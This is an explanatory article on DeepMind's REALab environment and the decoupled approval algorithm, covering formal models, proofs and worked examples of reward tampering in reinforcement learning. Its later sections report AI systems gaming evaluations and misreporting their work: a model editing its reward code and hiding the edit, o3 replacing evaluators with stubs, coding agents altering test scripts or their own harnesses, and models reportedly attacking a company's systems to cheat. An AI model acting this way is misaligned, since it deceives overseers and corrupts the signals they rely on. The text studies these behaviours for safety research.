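# REALab and decoupled approval: testing and removing the incentive to tamper with rewards in deep reinforcement learning

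## The problem of feedback that an agent can corrupt

Reward tampering occurs when a machine-learning agent corrupts the feedback it learns from, so that the feedback it observes differs from what its designers sent. AI safety researchers have long discussed versions of this under other names, such as wireheading, in which an agent stimulates its own reward mechanism directly. In November 2020, six researchers at DeepMind, an AI company in London, published two linked papers on the subject. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) describes a simulated 3D world in which an agent can push around the objects that store its rewards. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) proposes a small change to standard learning algorithms, proves that the change removes the incentive to tamper under a stated assumption, and tests it in that world.

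Both papers concern reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action using its policy, a rule that maps states to actions. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The goal of training is a policy with a high expected return, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the mathematical model of such an environment. In deep RL, a neural network represents the policy or the estimates of return used to choose actions.

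### The secure feedback assumption

In an MDP, the agent's actions cannot corrupt the reward it observes, which always equals the true reward. Kumar and colleagues call this the secure feedback assumption, and it is harmless in much of today's research. In a simulated game, for example, the program that computes the score sits outside the simulated world. A robotics laboratory can approximate this by keeping the robot away from the machines that calculate its rewards.

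The assumption fails once the feedback comes from something in the agent's environment. Both papers use the example of an automated personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. The obvious design is to ask the user periodically how satisfied they are and train the assistant to raise that rating. But the assistant also influences what the user sees and tries. If it steers the user towards addictive games, the user's preferences may become easier to predict and therefore easier to satisfy, and the ratings go up. The user might well have refused that change if asked beforehand. Uesato and colleagues add that the user might simply drift towards giving high ratings.

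Kumar and colleagues gathered mixed evidence on how easily software can shift people's preferences. Earlier experiments had shown that recommendation algorithms alter how much people say they enjoy films and jokes. On political polarisation, where the literature is largest, most large-scale experiments had found fairly mild effects, in both directions. The argument therefore depends on a prediction that important uses of RL will often need people to supply the feedback, and that more capable systems will have more ways of influencing them. An agent that doesn't tamper with its feedback today may merely lack the skill, so both papers study incentives, meaning the behaviour that a learning algorithm tends to reinforce, as well as the tampering that current agents manage.

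### Tampering and reward gaming

An agent can also collect unintended reward without corrupting anything, which is called reward gaming. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets. According to *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), the agent circled a small lagoon, hit the same targets repeatedly, and lost every race. The agent received the score exactly as the game computed it, but the score was a poor measure of how well it raced.

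Kumar and colleagues illustrate tampering with an imagined AI that manages an economy and is rewarded based on an aggregate of indicators such as unemployment, inflation and GDP. The AI finds a way to influence survey techniques so that reported unemployment falls while actual unemployment does not. The indicator may have been a good one, but the agent has interfered with its measurement. The same AI could also game its reward, since even a long list of indicators will leave out things that matter, which the AI may sacrifice.

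The two papers exclude gaming by assuming that feedback is accurate, meaning that what the designer supplies represents the designer's preferences. They drop only the assumption that feedback is secure. Any error in the signal when it reaches the agent must therefore be corruption, which an experimenter can measure. Assuming accuracy also limits what a success can show, because an algorithm that never tampers will still pursue a badly chosen objective.

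Tampering is harder to define when the supervisor is human. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) reserves the term for inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward. A user's mind is part of that process, so manipulating the user would seem to qualify. Yet *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), a study of language models trained on user ratings, calls the manipulation it observed "feedback gaming". It considers "tampering" better suited to deeper and more lasting effects, such as a change in the user's values, but concedes that the mathematics allows either reading. The DeepMind papers settle the question by defining correct feedback in terms of the user's preferences before any manipulation, so a rating inflated by manipulation counts as corrupt, however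 briefly the effect lasts.

### The corrupt feedback MDP

Kumar and colleagues formalize this by extending the MDP to a corrupt feedback MDP (CFMDP), a tuple (S, A, D, K, p, f, r, γ, c). The states S, actions A, distribution p over starting states, transition function f, reward function r and discount γ make up an ordinary MDP. The CFMDP adds a set K of queries, a set D of possible feedback and a corruption function c. The agent's designer also supplies a feedback function δ, which is not part of the CFMDP. One step runs as follows, with the same letters used for single elements of these sets.

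1. In state S, the agent takes an action A and sends a query K.
2. The feedback function returns the true feedback, D = δ(S, K).
3. The action moves the world to a next state S′.
4. The agent observes c(S′, K, D), which may differ from D.

The true feedback depends on the state before the action, but the corruption depends on the state after it, so an action can corrupt the feedback that the agent receives on the same step.

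| Part | Meaning | In the personal assistant |
|---|---|---|
| S | State | The world, including the user's state of mind and sources of information |
| A | Action | Moving the cursor, or sending text to an application |
| r | True reward | The user's satisfaction, by the preferences they held before any manipulation |
| K | Query | A question to the user, possibly about an action that the assistant did not take |
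| δ | Feedback function | The supervisor's rule for answering a query, such as rating the action it names |
| D | True feedback | The answer that an unmanipulated user would give |
| c | Corruption function | The difference between the user's idealised and reported preferences |
| c(S′, K, D) | Observed feedback | The rating that reaches the learning algorithm |

Suppose the user would score an evening of the addictive game at 3 out of 10 by the standards they held last month, but reports 8 after a month of the assistant's recommendations. Then D is 3, but the observed feedback is 8, and the assistant trains on that. Standard RL is the special case in which the query is always about the action just taken (K = A) and the feedback function is the true reward function (δ = r). If c also leaves every value unchanged, the secure feedback assumption holds and the problem is an ordinary MDP.

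The CFMDP fixes c before anyone has chosen a feedback function, although that choice affects what an agent can corrupt. For example, inaccurate news may lead a supervisor to approve of a bad action without changing the supervisor's bank balance, which is another possible source of reward. The CFMDP can represent both cases only if the modeller builds the difference into the states by hand. It also corrupts only the output of the feedback function and assumes that the inputs arrive intact. REALab relaxes both assumptions, because its corruption comes from simulated physics acting on registers, the movable objects that store feedback.

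### Two designers

Ordinary RL uses one reward function both to define how well the agent has done and to train it. Kumar and colleagues assign these jobs to two people. An environment designer specifies the task and its true reward function r, which is used only for evaluation. An agent designer, who knows r, chooses the learning algorithm and the feedback function δ, and tries to produce an agent that scores well on r. The feedback can be a reward, a demonstration of what to do, or advice about the value of an action. The agent designer may also build a copy of r into the world and use it as feedback, but its outputs can then be corrupted like any other feedback.

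A small experiment from 2017 illustrates why success has to be measured in a way the agent can't influence. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return of each action, to train an agent on a grid where some tiles had a true reward of 0.9. One corrupt tile displayed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. The agent settled on the corrupt tile. Its average observed reward was 0.924 and its average true reward was 0.009, so anyone judging it by its training signal would have thought it nearly perfect.

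The division of roles also explains why it counts as a failure when an agent trained on corrupted rewards learns to maximize them. In a CFMDP, the agent designer chose the training signal, could have chosen another, and is responsible for the result. When Kumar, Uesato and colleagues announced drafts of the two papers, they wrote that the reply "but the agent maximized its given reward function" usually starts from the wrong framing. Earlier test environments, such as AI Safety Gridworlds, trained agents on one function and scored them on another, but the environment supplied both, so it was unclear how any agent was supposed to learn the function it never saw.

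### Why every remedy needs an assumption

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved a limit on what any agent can achieve in the corrupt reward MDP. In this forerunner of the CFMDP, the only feedback is a reward for the current state. They measure a policy by its regret, which is how much less true reward it earns than the best policy for its environment. If the environment might contain any true reward function and any corruption function, with rewards on an evenly spaced grid between 0 and 1, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

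Any environment has a mirror image, in which a state with true reward x has true reward 1 − x instead. The rewards can be corrupted so that the agent observes the same ones in both environments, and any given policy then behaves the same way in each. Let M and m be the highest and lowest expected totals of true reward that any policy could collect in the original, and G the expected total that the given policy collects there. Its regret is M − G in the original and G − m in the mirror image. These add up to M − m, the largest regret that any policy could have in the original, so the given policy's regret is at least half of that in at least one of the two environments.

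The paper gives the example of a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The robot might suspect that reading and bake cakes instead, but it cannot observe which reading is corrupt, and it may be the one for cakes. The theorem concerns the worst case over every conceivable corruption, so it rules out a remedy that works for all of them but does not show that learning must fail in any particular real setting. Moderate restrictions on the corruption may not be enough either. The same paper constructs environments with a known cap on the number of corrupt states in which even an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward does almost as badly as possible. Uesato and colleagues therefore prove their results for one restricted class, in which corruption shifts the feedback by the same amount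 regardless of the action queried.

### Earlier proposals

Decoupled approval draws on approval-directed agents, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014 in an essay also available as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after long consideration, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. It does not plan towards any further goal of its own. In one version, the overseer may also rate actions that the agent did not take, and the agent learns from these ratings. Christiano called this promising but would not have used it where the stakes were high. The essay leaves the hard part, predicting approval, to an unspecified black box. It gives no training algorithm for neural networks and no proof about what such training would reinforce.

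A paper by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues introduced decoupled feedback. In standard RL, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so if a corrupt state displays a high reward, the agent never gets evidence against it. With decoupled feedback, the agent can learn about one state while in another. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask someone how much reward it should get for showering. If at most q states are corrupt, and the agent can check each state's reward from more than 2q states, a majority vote gives the true reward. The proof is for an idealised Bayesian agent that weighs every hypothesis about its environment, which is rarely computable in practice. The paper's gridworld experiments instead tested choosing randomly among high-reward states, and did not use deep learning.

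Under current-reward-function optimisation, the agent scores every imagined future with the reward function it has now, so it gains nothing directly by rewriting that function for later use. Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested the idea in 2007, and Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter analysed it in a 2019 paper that they later revised with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues found that an agent that foresees how a new reward function would change its later behaviour has a reason to protect the old one, even against its users' corrections. A variant that plans as if the present function would govern all its future actions avoids this, provided that the reward depends only on the state and that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. The paper's proposed next steps included turning such principles into practical, scalable algorithms and testing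 them where tampering is possible. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, still found no practical evaluation of the idea among the earlier works they reviewed. Uesato and colleagues describe their own experiments as the first, to their knowledge, to study tampering incentives in agents with neural-network policies.

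## How REALab puts the reward inside the world

REALab (a recursive acronym for "REALab Embedded Agency Lab") takes an ordinary simulated task and removes the reward channel, which normally carries the reward securely from the simulator to the learning algorithm. All feedback must instead pass through objects in the simulated world. Kumar and colleagues implemented simple 3D games in which an agent controls an avatar, sees the world in first person, and looks for apples among walls, gates and buttons. The apples are worth points, but the agent finds this out only by reading blocks that it can also push, carry or throw.

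### Registers, meters and feedback providers

Each register stores a number as a physical property of an object, such as the position or orientation of a block. Writing to the register moves the object to encode a new number, and reading the register measures that property. Between a write and a read, the object obeys the same physics as everything else, so anything that moves it changes the number.

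A feedback provider stands in for the supervisor, who may be a person, a program or a mixture. Like an agent, it receives observations and takes actions, but it acts only by writing to registers. It observes what the agent observes, plus the readings of any registers the agent designer connects to it. The designer may build any knowledge into the provider, even a trained policy that solves the task, because supervisors know things that the agent has to learn. Building the same policy into the agent would defeat the purpose. For cases where it is unclear what knowledge may be built into the agent, Kumar and colleagues suggest a stricter protocol that uses a class of tasks. The provider knows the details of the current task, but the agent can learn which task it faces only through feedback.

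The agent's view of the world may not reveal everything that the feedback should depend on, so REALab has meters, which measure quantities such as the number of apples collected so far directly from the simulator's full state. A meter writes its measurement to a special register that feedback providers can read but agents cannot. But the agent can move the register and so mislead the supervisor about the score before the supervisor gives any feedback.

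With one register for queries and one for feedback, a time step runs as follows.

1. The agent chooses an action and writes a query, such as an action it wants the supervisor to score, to the query register.
2. The feedback provider reads the query and any meter registers, computes the feedback, and writes it to the feedback register.
3. The simulation moves forward. The avatar acts, objects collide, and blocks may shift.
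4. The agent reads the feedback register, and the learning algorithm trains on whatever number it finds there.

These are the steps of the CFMDP, and the physics in step 3 is the corruption function. To reproduce standard RL, the designer has the provider read a score meter and write the change in score since the previous step. If nothing disturbs the registers, the agent learns as it would in an ordinary simulator.

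### A register made of two blocks

The main type of register consists of a base block and an offset block. Reading the register returns the offset block's position minus the base block's position along one axis. Writing to it moves only the offset block, placing it relative to the base block's original position, even if the base block has since moved.

Suppose the base block starts at 2 and the offset block at 3, so the register stores a reward of 1. The table shows the stored reward under two kinds of tampering.

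| Event | Base block | Offset block | Last value written | Value read | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider writes 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent pushes the offset block to 15 | 2 | 15 | 1 | 13 | +12 |
| Provider writes 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent pushes the base block to −10 | −10 | 3 | 1 | 13 | +12 |
| Provider writes 0 | −10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | +12 |
| Provider writes 1 | −10 | 3 | 1 | 13 | +12 |

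Both pushes produce the same immediate reading of 13. The next write corrects the first push by putting the offset block back in its place. Writing never moves the base block, so after the second push every later reading is 12 too high until something pushes that block again. If an apple adds 1 to the score only once, an agent that pushes the base block early collects far more observed reward than one that spends its time on apples.

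Kumar and colleagues designed the register this way to model two kinds of influence on a person. Moving the offset block is like swaying a single answer, and moving the base block is like permanently changing the person's preferences. They argue that tampering with a supervisor's answers and tampering with the supervisor's judgement are equivalent for the agent if it observes the same feedback at every step. This is their reply to the possible objection that the blocks model only tampering with answers.

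### Measuring corruption without judging intent

The experimenter can measure a register's corruption as the difference between the value written to it and the value later read from it, shown in the last column of the table. The main measure of success is still the true return, which is the agent's total true reward.

Neither the true return nor the amount of corruption is enough on its own to show whether an agent has learned to tamper. A low true return may mean that it has, or only that it never learned to navigate, and the amount of corruption helps to tell these apart. But corruption can also be harmless or accidental. An agent might knock a block over while exploring, or disturb a register that matters little to the task, and still collect its apples. In some environments, the physics may shift a register without the agent causing it.

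Kumar and colleagues concede that they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to maintain the feedback mechanism. They recommend comparing both measures with those of a baseline agent design. If a new design causes much less corruption and earns a higher true return than a standard RL agent trained in the same world, the difference is good evidence about the incentives each design creates, because both agents had the same opportunities to tamper and the same risk of accidents. A different baseline or arrangement of blocks could change the result.

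### What a pass or a failure means

Kumar and colleagues call REALab a "valid but incomplete" unit test for tampering, borrowing the software term for a small automatic check on one part of a program. If an agent design tampers in REALab, people should be very wary of using it where tampering is possible, but a design that passes may still fail in the real world. This rests on what they admit is a subjective judgement that avoiding tampering is no harder in REALab than outside it.

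They defend that judgement by considering remedies that might pass the test too easily. A designer could train a neural network to recognise tampering and have the feedback provider penalise the agent or end the episode whenever the network detects it. This works only if the network recognises every form of tampering. There are many ways to move a block, some without direct contact, but far more ways to mislead a person. A designer could also put the registers somewhere inaccessible and add tripwires. An agent in REALab can collect apples without going near a register, but a personal assistant has to deal with its user. Both remedies could therefore succeed in REALab and fail in use.

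Failure in REALab is a valid warning, with a qualification. REALab places every feedback component within the agent's influence, and moving a block can yield much more reward than an apple. A failure therefore shows that the learning algorithm will exploit corruption when it is accessible and highly rewarding. The algorithm could still be safe to use when the scoring program really is out of the agent's reach, but someone who relies on human ratings could not assume that it is.

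A pass is harder to interpret, because the agent may not have discovered that it could tamper. During development, when the registers were too far from the apples, agents did not explore enough to learn what moving the registers would do, and the researchers had to adjust the distance. A standard RL agent would have looked safe in those layouts. A pass is therefore informative only in layouts where a baseline agent with a known incentive to tamper does tamper.

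The underlying limitation is that the tasks have little to do with the registers. An agent can solve every implemented task without being aware of the registers. But in many real applications, learning the task also teaches the agent how to tamper. For example, an assistant that can predict how its user will respond to a suggestion has learned much of what it needs to manipulate that user. Kumar and colleagues propose future tasks that require the agent to move registers.

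REALab's registers also can't carry the large amounts of information that current-reward-function optimisation requires, because a two-block register holds only one number. In one of DeepMind's experiments, the agent's observation went straight to the feedback provider because the registers couldn't carry it. The blocks also allow few kinds of corruption. An agent can change the feedback for one step or shift it permanently by a constant, but it can't permanently raise the feedback for one particular action. A constant shift is the same whichever action the agent queries, so it belongs to the restricted class of corruption for which Uesato and colleagues prove their results. REALab's blocks can't test their method against lasting corruption outside that class.

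The agent's own program and neural network also remain outside the simulated world. Botworld, a 2014 platform by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein that inspired REALab's registers, goes further by building agents and their surroundings from the same parts. But its agents must be written in a special-purpose language, while REALab accepts ordinary deep RL agents in Python.

DeepMind built REALab on an internal simulator that uses the Unity game engine, and the paper presents it as an idea that other researchers can use in their own simulators. REALab does not seem to have been released publicly, and none of the later test environments described below builds on it.

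### Gridworlds with a hidden score

REALab's closest well-known predecessor is AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid environments that Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017. Some of them, including Tomato Watering, score agents on a hidden function. In Tomato Watering, the agent receives reward for tomatoes that appear watered, and one tile makes all of them appear watered while they actually dry out. The designers wrote that tile into the rules, whereas an agent in REALab may find ways to tamper that nobody planned. Gridworlds run much faster than REALab, which makes experiments easier to repeat.

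In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the gridworlds into text and gave them to language models without training on the tasks. In Tomato Watering, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 and a hidden reward of 3.41, out of a possible hidden reward of about 15. Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both, the highest hidden reward of the four models tested.

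The gap between GPT-5-mini's observed and hidden reward shows that the observed reward was wrong, but is little evidence of why the model acted as it did. The prompts included the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions, but not the goal, so a model could have stepped on the special tile without trying to deceive anyone. Good scores can also be misleading. In a gridworld that tests whether agents resist interruption, a related Qwen model earned a nearly perfect hidden score because it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models with RL and found that the gap between observed and hidden reward widened. The four training environments did not include Tomato Watering, so that finding concerns reward gaming more than tampering.

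### Coding agents within reach of their own tests

Coding agents have a link between task and feedback that REALab lacks. They work by reading and editing files, and the tests or scoring code used to evaluate them are often files in the same workspace, so the skills they need to do the task are largely the same ones they would need to tamper with the feedback.

The same files also create opportunities for reward gaming. The Qwen team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes test-oracle tampering, in which an agent changes the tests or their expected outputs, from visible-test overfitting, in which it writes code specialised to the tests it can see. Overfitting counts as gaming because it leaves the feedback intact. Many studies report both as "reward hacking", so their headline rates can't be read as rates of tampering.

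Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) was an early demonstration of reward tampering in language models. The company trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious dishonesty, from echoing a user's political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. It then gave the model access to a version of its own reward code. The model edited the code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the edit in seven of those. A model trained only to be helpful made no attempt in 100,000 trials. The researchers never trained the model with editable reward code, so the tampering had generalised from milder cheating. But they had deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model that it was in training, and given it a private scratchpad for planning.

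A year later, models were tampering without any such preparation. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of OpenAI's o3 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. On one programming task, o3 replaced the evaluator with a stub that reported success for every solution. On another, it changed how the software compared two values, so that any answer matched the correct one. METR detected reward hacking of any kind in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks where the model could see the entire scoring function. This resembles DeepMind's experience with registers placed too far from the apples, but RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software.

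METR also had evidence about intent that a REALab agent can't provide. After o3 planned one of its hacks, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" each time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its actions were acceptable. The models received no reward for their scores in these evaluations, so METR interprets the behaviour as learned in training. In REALab, by contrast, researchers can watch an agent learn to tamper from the corrupted reward itself.

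In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) made the measurements most similar to REALab's. They asked agents to improve a machine-learning model in a workspace that also contained the evaluation script, and compared the reported score with one from a trusted copy. Agents that were not told to cheat tried to alter the evaluation in about half of episodes. The language models were small, and half of the episodes came from each of two agent designs, so the figure could reflect one design that usually edited the script and one that rarely did. Like Kumar and colleagues, Atinafu and Cohen did not treat every discrepancy as tampering. Agents that changed nothing still produced mismatched scores in 11 of 240 episodes, so they counted a mismatch as tampering only if there was also evidence of interference.

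Scoring the work with a clean copy of the evaluator outside the workspace reduced successful tampering to zero and increased the median running time by 25–31%. This is the remedy of moving the registers out of reach, which is often practical for code but depends on the agent staying inside its workspace. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been assigned.

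Some agents can also edit the software that runs and improves them, which REALab's agents could not do. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, examined published runs of four such systems and one automated research system. An AI auditor flagged tampering in all five, in 18.3% to 84.6% of iterations depending on the system. In the two systems with the longest runs, some changes from the first ten iterations survived in the final best agent after 80 to 100 iterations, just as a displaced base block in REALab distorts every later reading. The rates are uncertain because, in tests with planted edits, the auditor caught about 75% of the tampering and wrongly flagged about 6% of the harmless changes. The definition of tampering was also broad, covering problems such as unauthorised access and missing records.

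Other recent evidence suggests that capable models often cheat without touching the scoring code. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR estimated that the model could complete 11.3-hour tasks half the time if cheating counted as failure, and tasks of over 270 hours half the time if it counted as success. The examples METR gave involved exposing hidden tests and extracting an expected answer, which leave the scoring itself unchanged.

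*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. The models could edit the tests, and an edited test would have counted as a pass. Sonnet 5.5 cheated in 21.7% of runs, Opus 5.5 in 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 in 1.7%, always by writing a special case into the solution. In 240 of the runs, the tests contradicted one another, so a model could have passed by rewriting them but not by adding a single special case. No model passed any of these runs.

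## How decoupled approval removes the incentive, and when it fails

Suppose the personal assistant had to describe each action to its user and wait for a score before carrying it out. If it proposed an evening of the addictive game, the user would judge the idea before the game could change their preferences, and the action could not affect its own score. Uesato and colleagues call this human-in-the-loop approval. It is impractical because an agent that learns over millions of steps can't wait for a person at each one. Their alternative, decoupled approval, provides a similar benefit without the wait, and it has two parts.

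One part of decoupled approval is myopic optimisation, in which the agent maximises only its next score because the supervisor's score for an action already accounts for its long-term consequences. Any standard RL algorithm does this with a discount factor of zero. The agent then gains nothing by arranging a chance to tamper later, but it still gains from any action that immediately inflates its own score.

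Decoupling removes that remaining gain. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the answer. The two actions may be the same by chance. If the action it carries out inflates the score, the inflation is credited to whichever action it asked about. The supervisor's approval must also account for an action's long-term consequences, because the agent usually doesn't see what the queried action would have led to and so has no later rewards to add up.

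### Incentives as properties of an algorithm

Uesato and colleagues analyse how the learning algorithm's update rule changes the policy, whereas most earlier analyses of tampering assumed that the agent maximises a known utility function. An algorithm has aligned convergence incentives if its policy converges, with probability 1, to one that maximises true approval in every state. It has aligned update incentives if, in every state, the average update never lowers the expected true approval there. Neither definition covers how fast the agent learns.

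The proofs assume additive, query-independent corruption. The observed approval for a query k is δ(s, k) + c(s′), where s′ is the state reached after the action. The offset c(s′) can depend on the action taken, but not on the query. A button that adds 10 to every score satisfies this assumption.

Ordinary approval-based RL fails even under this assumption. The agent always receives feedback on the action it has just taken, so it maximises the approval δ(s, a) plus the expected offset that a causes. Suppose one state has an offset of L, all others have none, and the probability of reaching that state is higher by D under a tampering action than under the best action. The agent then prefers tampering whenever D × L exceeds the difference in approval between the two actions.

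### The policy-gradient version

Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters θ of a policy π to make high-scoring actions more likely. Decoupled approval policy gradients (DA-PG) repeats four steps.

1. Observe the current state s.
2. Draw an action a and a query k independently from π.
3. Carry out a, which moves the world to s′, and receive the observed approval d̃ for k.
4. Add α d̃ ∇log π(k | s) to θ, where α is the learning rate.

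Moving θ in the direction of the vector ∇log π(k | s) makes k more likely. Statisticians call this vector the score function, but it is unrelated to the supervisor's scores. Setting k = a in step 2 gives the ordinary algorithm.

The main proposition is that DA-PG's expected update equals the one that the ordinary algorithm would make with uncorrupted approval. The proof starts by splitting the observed approval into its two parts:

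E[(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] × E[∇log π(k | s)]

The corruption term factors into a product because s′ depends on a, which the agent drew independently of k. The last factor is the average of the score function over queries, Σ π(k | s) ∇log π(k | s) = Σ ∇π(k | s). This is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1, so the factor is zero. The corruption term therefore averages to zero, however large the corruption is. In the ordinary algorithm, k and a are the same draw, so the term does not factor this way.

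In the paper's two-action example, the good action has an approval of 1 and the tampering action has an approval of 0, but taking the tampering action adds 10 to whatever approval the agent observes. A softmax policy gives each action a number called a logit and makes actions with higher logits more likely. When both actions are equally likely, the score function for the tampering action's logit is +0.5 if the query is the tampering action and −0.5 if it is the good one. Multiplying this by the observed approval gives the gradient estimate for that logit.

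| Action taken | Action queried | Observed approval | Push on the tampering logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 1 | −0.5 |
| Good | Tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering | Good | 11 | −5.5 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 10 | +5 |

With decoupling, all four rows are equally likely and the average push is −0.25, so the agent learns to tamper less. The average would also be −0.25 with no corruption, as the proposition requires. Without decoupling, only the first and last rows can occur, and the average is +2.25.

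The proposition covers only the average push, and the corruption still adds noise. In this example, the standard deviation of a single push is about 3.7 with corruption and 0.25 without it, so the agent may need many more samples to find the right direction.

The right average update leads to a good policy only under further assumptions. Uesato and colleagues prove aligned update incentives for policies that mix two fixed experts and learn only the proportions. They prove convergence to the best policy when expected approval is a concave function of the parameters, which is rarely true of a neural network. In the two-action example, they ran DA-PG 100 times from random starting points, and in 95 runs it favoured the good action more than 80% of the time. In the other five, the initial policy favoured tampering so strongly that the agent never explored enough to learn otherwise. The ordinary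 algorithm did not reach the 80% threshold in any of its runs.

### Why Q-learning needs a correction

A Q-learning agent usually chooses the action k with the highest estimate Q(s, k) in the current state s. With a discount of zero, these are simply estimates of approval. In decoupled approval Q-learning (DA-QL), the agent draws its action and its query separately, usually choosing the current favourite for each and occasionally choosing at random. It then moves the estimate for the query part of the way towards the observed approval:

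Q(s, k) ← (1 − α) Q(s, k) + α d̃

Separate draws are not enough. Suppose the estimates in the two-action example favour tampering, so that the agent tampers in 90% of its actions and asks about tampering in 90% of its queries. Corruption then adds 9 to the average score for either query, so queries about the good action average 10 and queries about tampering average 9. The good action's estimate rises towards 10 slowly because the agent seldom asks about it.

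When the good action's estimate finally overtakes tampering's, the agent switches to taking and querying the good action 90% of the time. The average corruption drops to 1, so queries about the good action average only 2. Its estimate falls quickly because the agent queries it so often. The estimate for tampering stays near 9 because the agent rarely updates it, and tampering soon leads again. Uesato and colleagues saw this pattern of slow climbs and sudden drops in their runs, with tampering ahead on almost every step.

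They attribute the failure to confounding. At any one step the query and the action are independent, but both depend on a policy that changes during training. So over the whole run, the agent asks about tampering mostly in periods when it is also tampering.

The remedy is an importance-sampling correction, which divides the learning rate by the probability of the query:

α = α₀ / (M(s) π_K(k | s))

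Here α₀ is a constant, M(s) is the number of visits to the state, and π_K is the policy that chooses queries. If the agent rarely asks about an action, its estimate now gets a larger adjustment each time it does. On average, every estimate moves the same fraction of the way towards its target, so corruption raises or lowers them all together. The difference between any two estimates converges, with probability 1, to the difference in true approval, so the estimates rank the actions correctly even though they may be too high.

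Uesato and colleagues tested this in 100 runs of each algorithm on the two-action example, drawing the initial estimates from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. They counted how often the estimates favoured the good action during a run.

| Algorithm | Runs that favoured the good action over 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| DA-QL | 98% |
| DA-QL without the correction | 15% |
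| Approval Q-learning without decoupling | 0% |

Both versions of DA-QL received the same feedback function but learned different policies, so the feedback function alone doesn't determine what an algorithm optimises. Without the correction, the result depended on the actions' initial values. When the good action started at 0 and tampering at −1, the uncorrected version often learned the good behaviour, while ordinary approval Q-learning went straight to tampering.

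### Corruption that favours one action

Uesato and colleagues say that their assumption about corruption is too strong for many real settings. However, the requirement that corruption add to the true score matters less than the other half of the assumption. Suppose tampering makes the user give every action 10 out of 10 for one step, replacing the true score. If the agent tampers with probability p, an action with approval δ gets an average score of (1 − p)δ + 10p. This shrinks the differences between actions' scores but keeps their order, so DA-PG still updates the policy in the right direction unless the agent tampers all the time.

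Losing query independence does more damage. A self-aggrandising action, when taken, raises the observed score specifically for queries about itself. Suppose the +10 in the two-action example applies only to queries about the tampering action. If the agent takes that action with probability p, the observed scores average 10p for queries about it and 1 for queries about the good action. Training therefore reinforces tampering once p exceeds 0.1. At p = 0.5, the average push on the tampering logit is +1 instead of −0.25.

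Decoupling still helps below the threshold. An agent that starts by tampering on 5% of steps tends to tamper less over time, whereas without decoupling, training pushes it towards tampering at every value of p. In this example the threshold is the approval gap divided by the bonus, so a bonus of 1,000 would lower it to 0.1%.

This arithmetic fits a conjecture by Uesato and colleagues that update incentives may stay aligned with high probability as long as the agent is sufficiently unlikely to choose self-aggrandising actions at each step. They suspect that this helps decoupled approval in settings that break the strict assumption, which they say include their own REALab environments.

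The conjecture looks less promising for lasting corruption. Suppose one act of tampering permanently added 10 to the feedback on queries about the tampering action. That feedback would average 10 from then on, even if the agent never tampered again, and training would reinforce tampering at any p. The addictive game may be such a case. A hooked user will probably give higher scores to suggestions of more games, but not to help with a tax return. REALab's two-block registers can't reproduce this case.

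### What the supervisor has to know

The supervisor can be what Uesato and colleagues call tampering-agnostic, meaning they do not have to recognise tampering. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who reviewed the paper in the Alignment Newsletter, considers the remaining requirement fairly weak. Shah imagines an assistant that trains on satisfaction ratings stored in a file and proposes to rewrite the file. The user only has to notice that rewriting it doesn't help with being a good assistant, not that it would corrupt the training signal.

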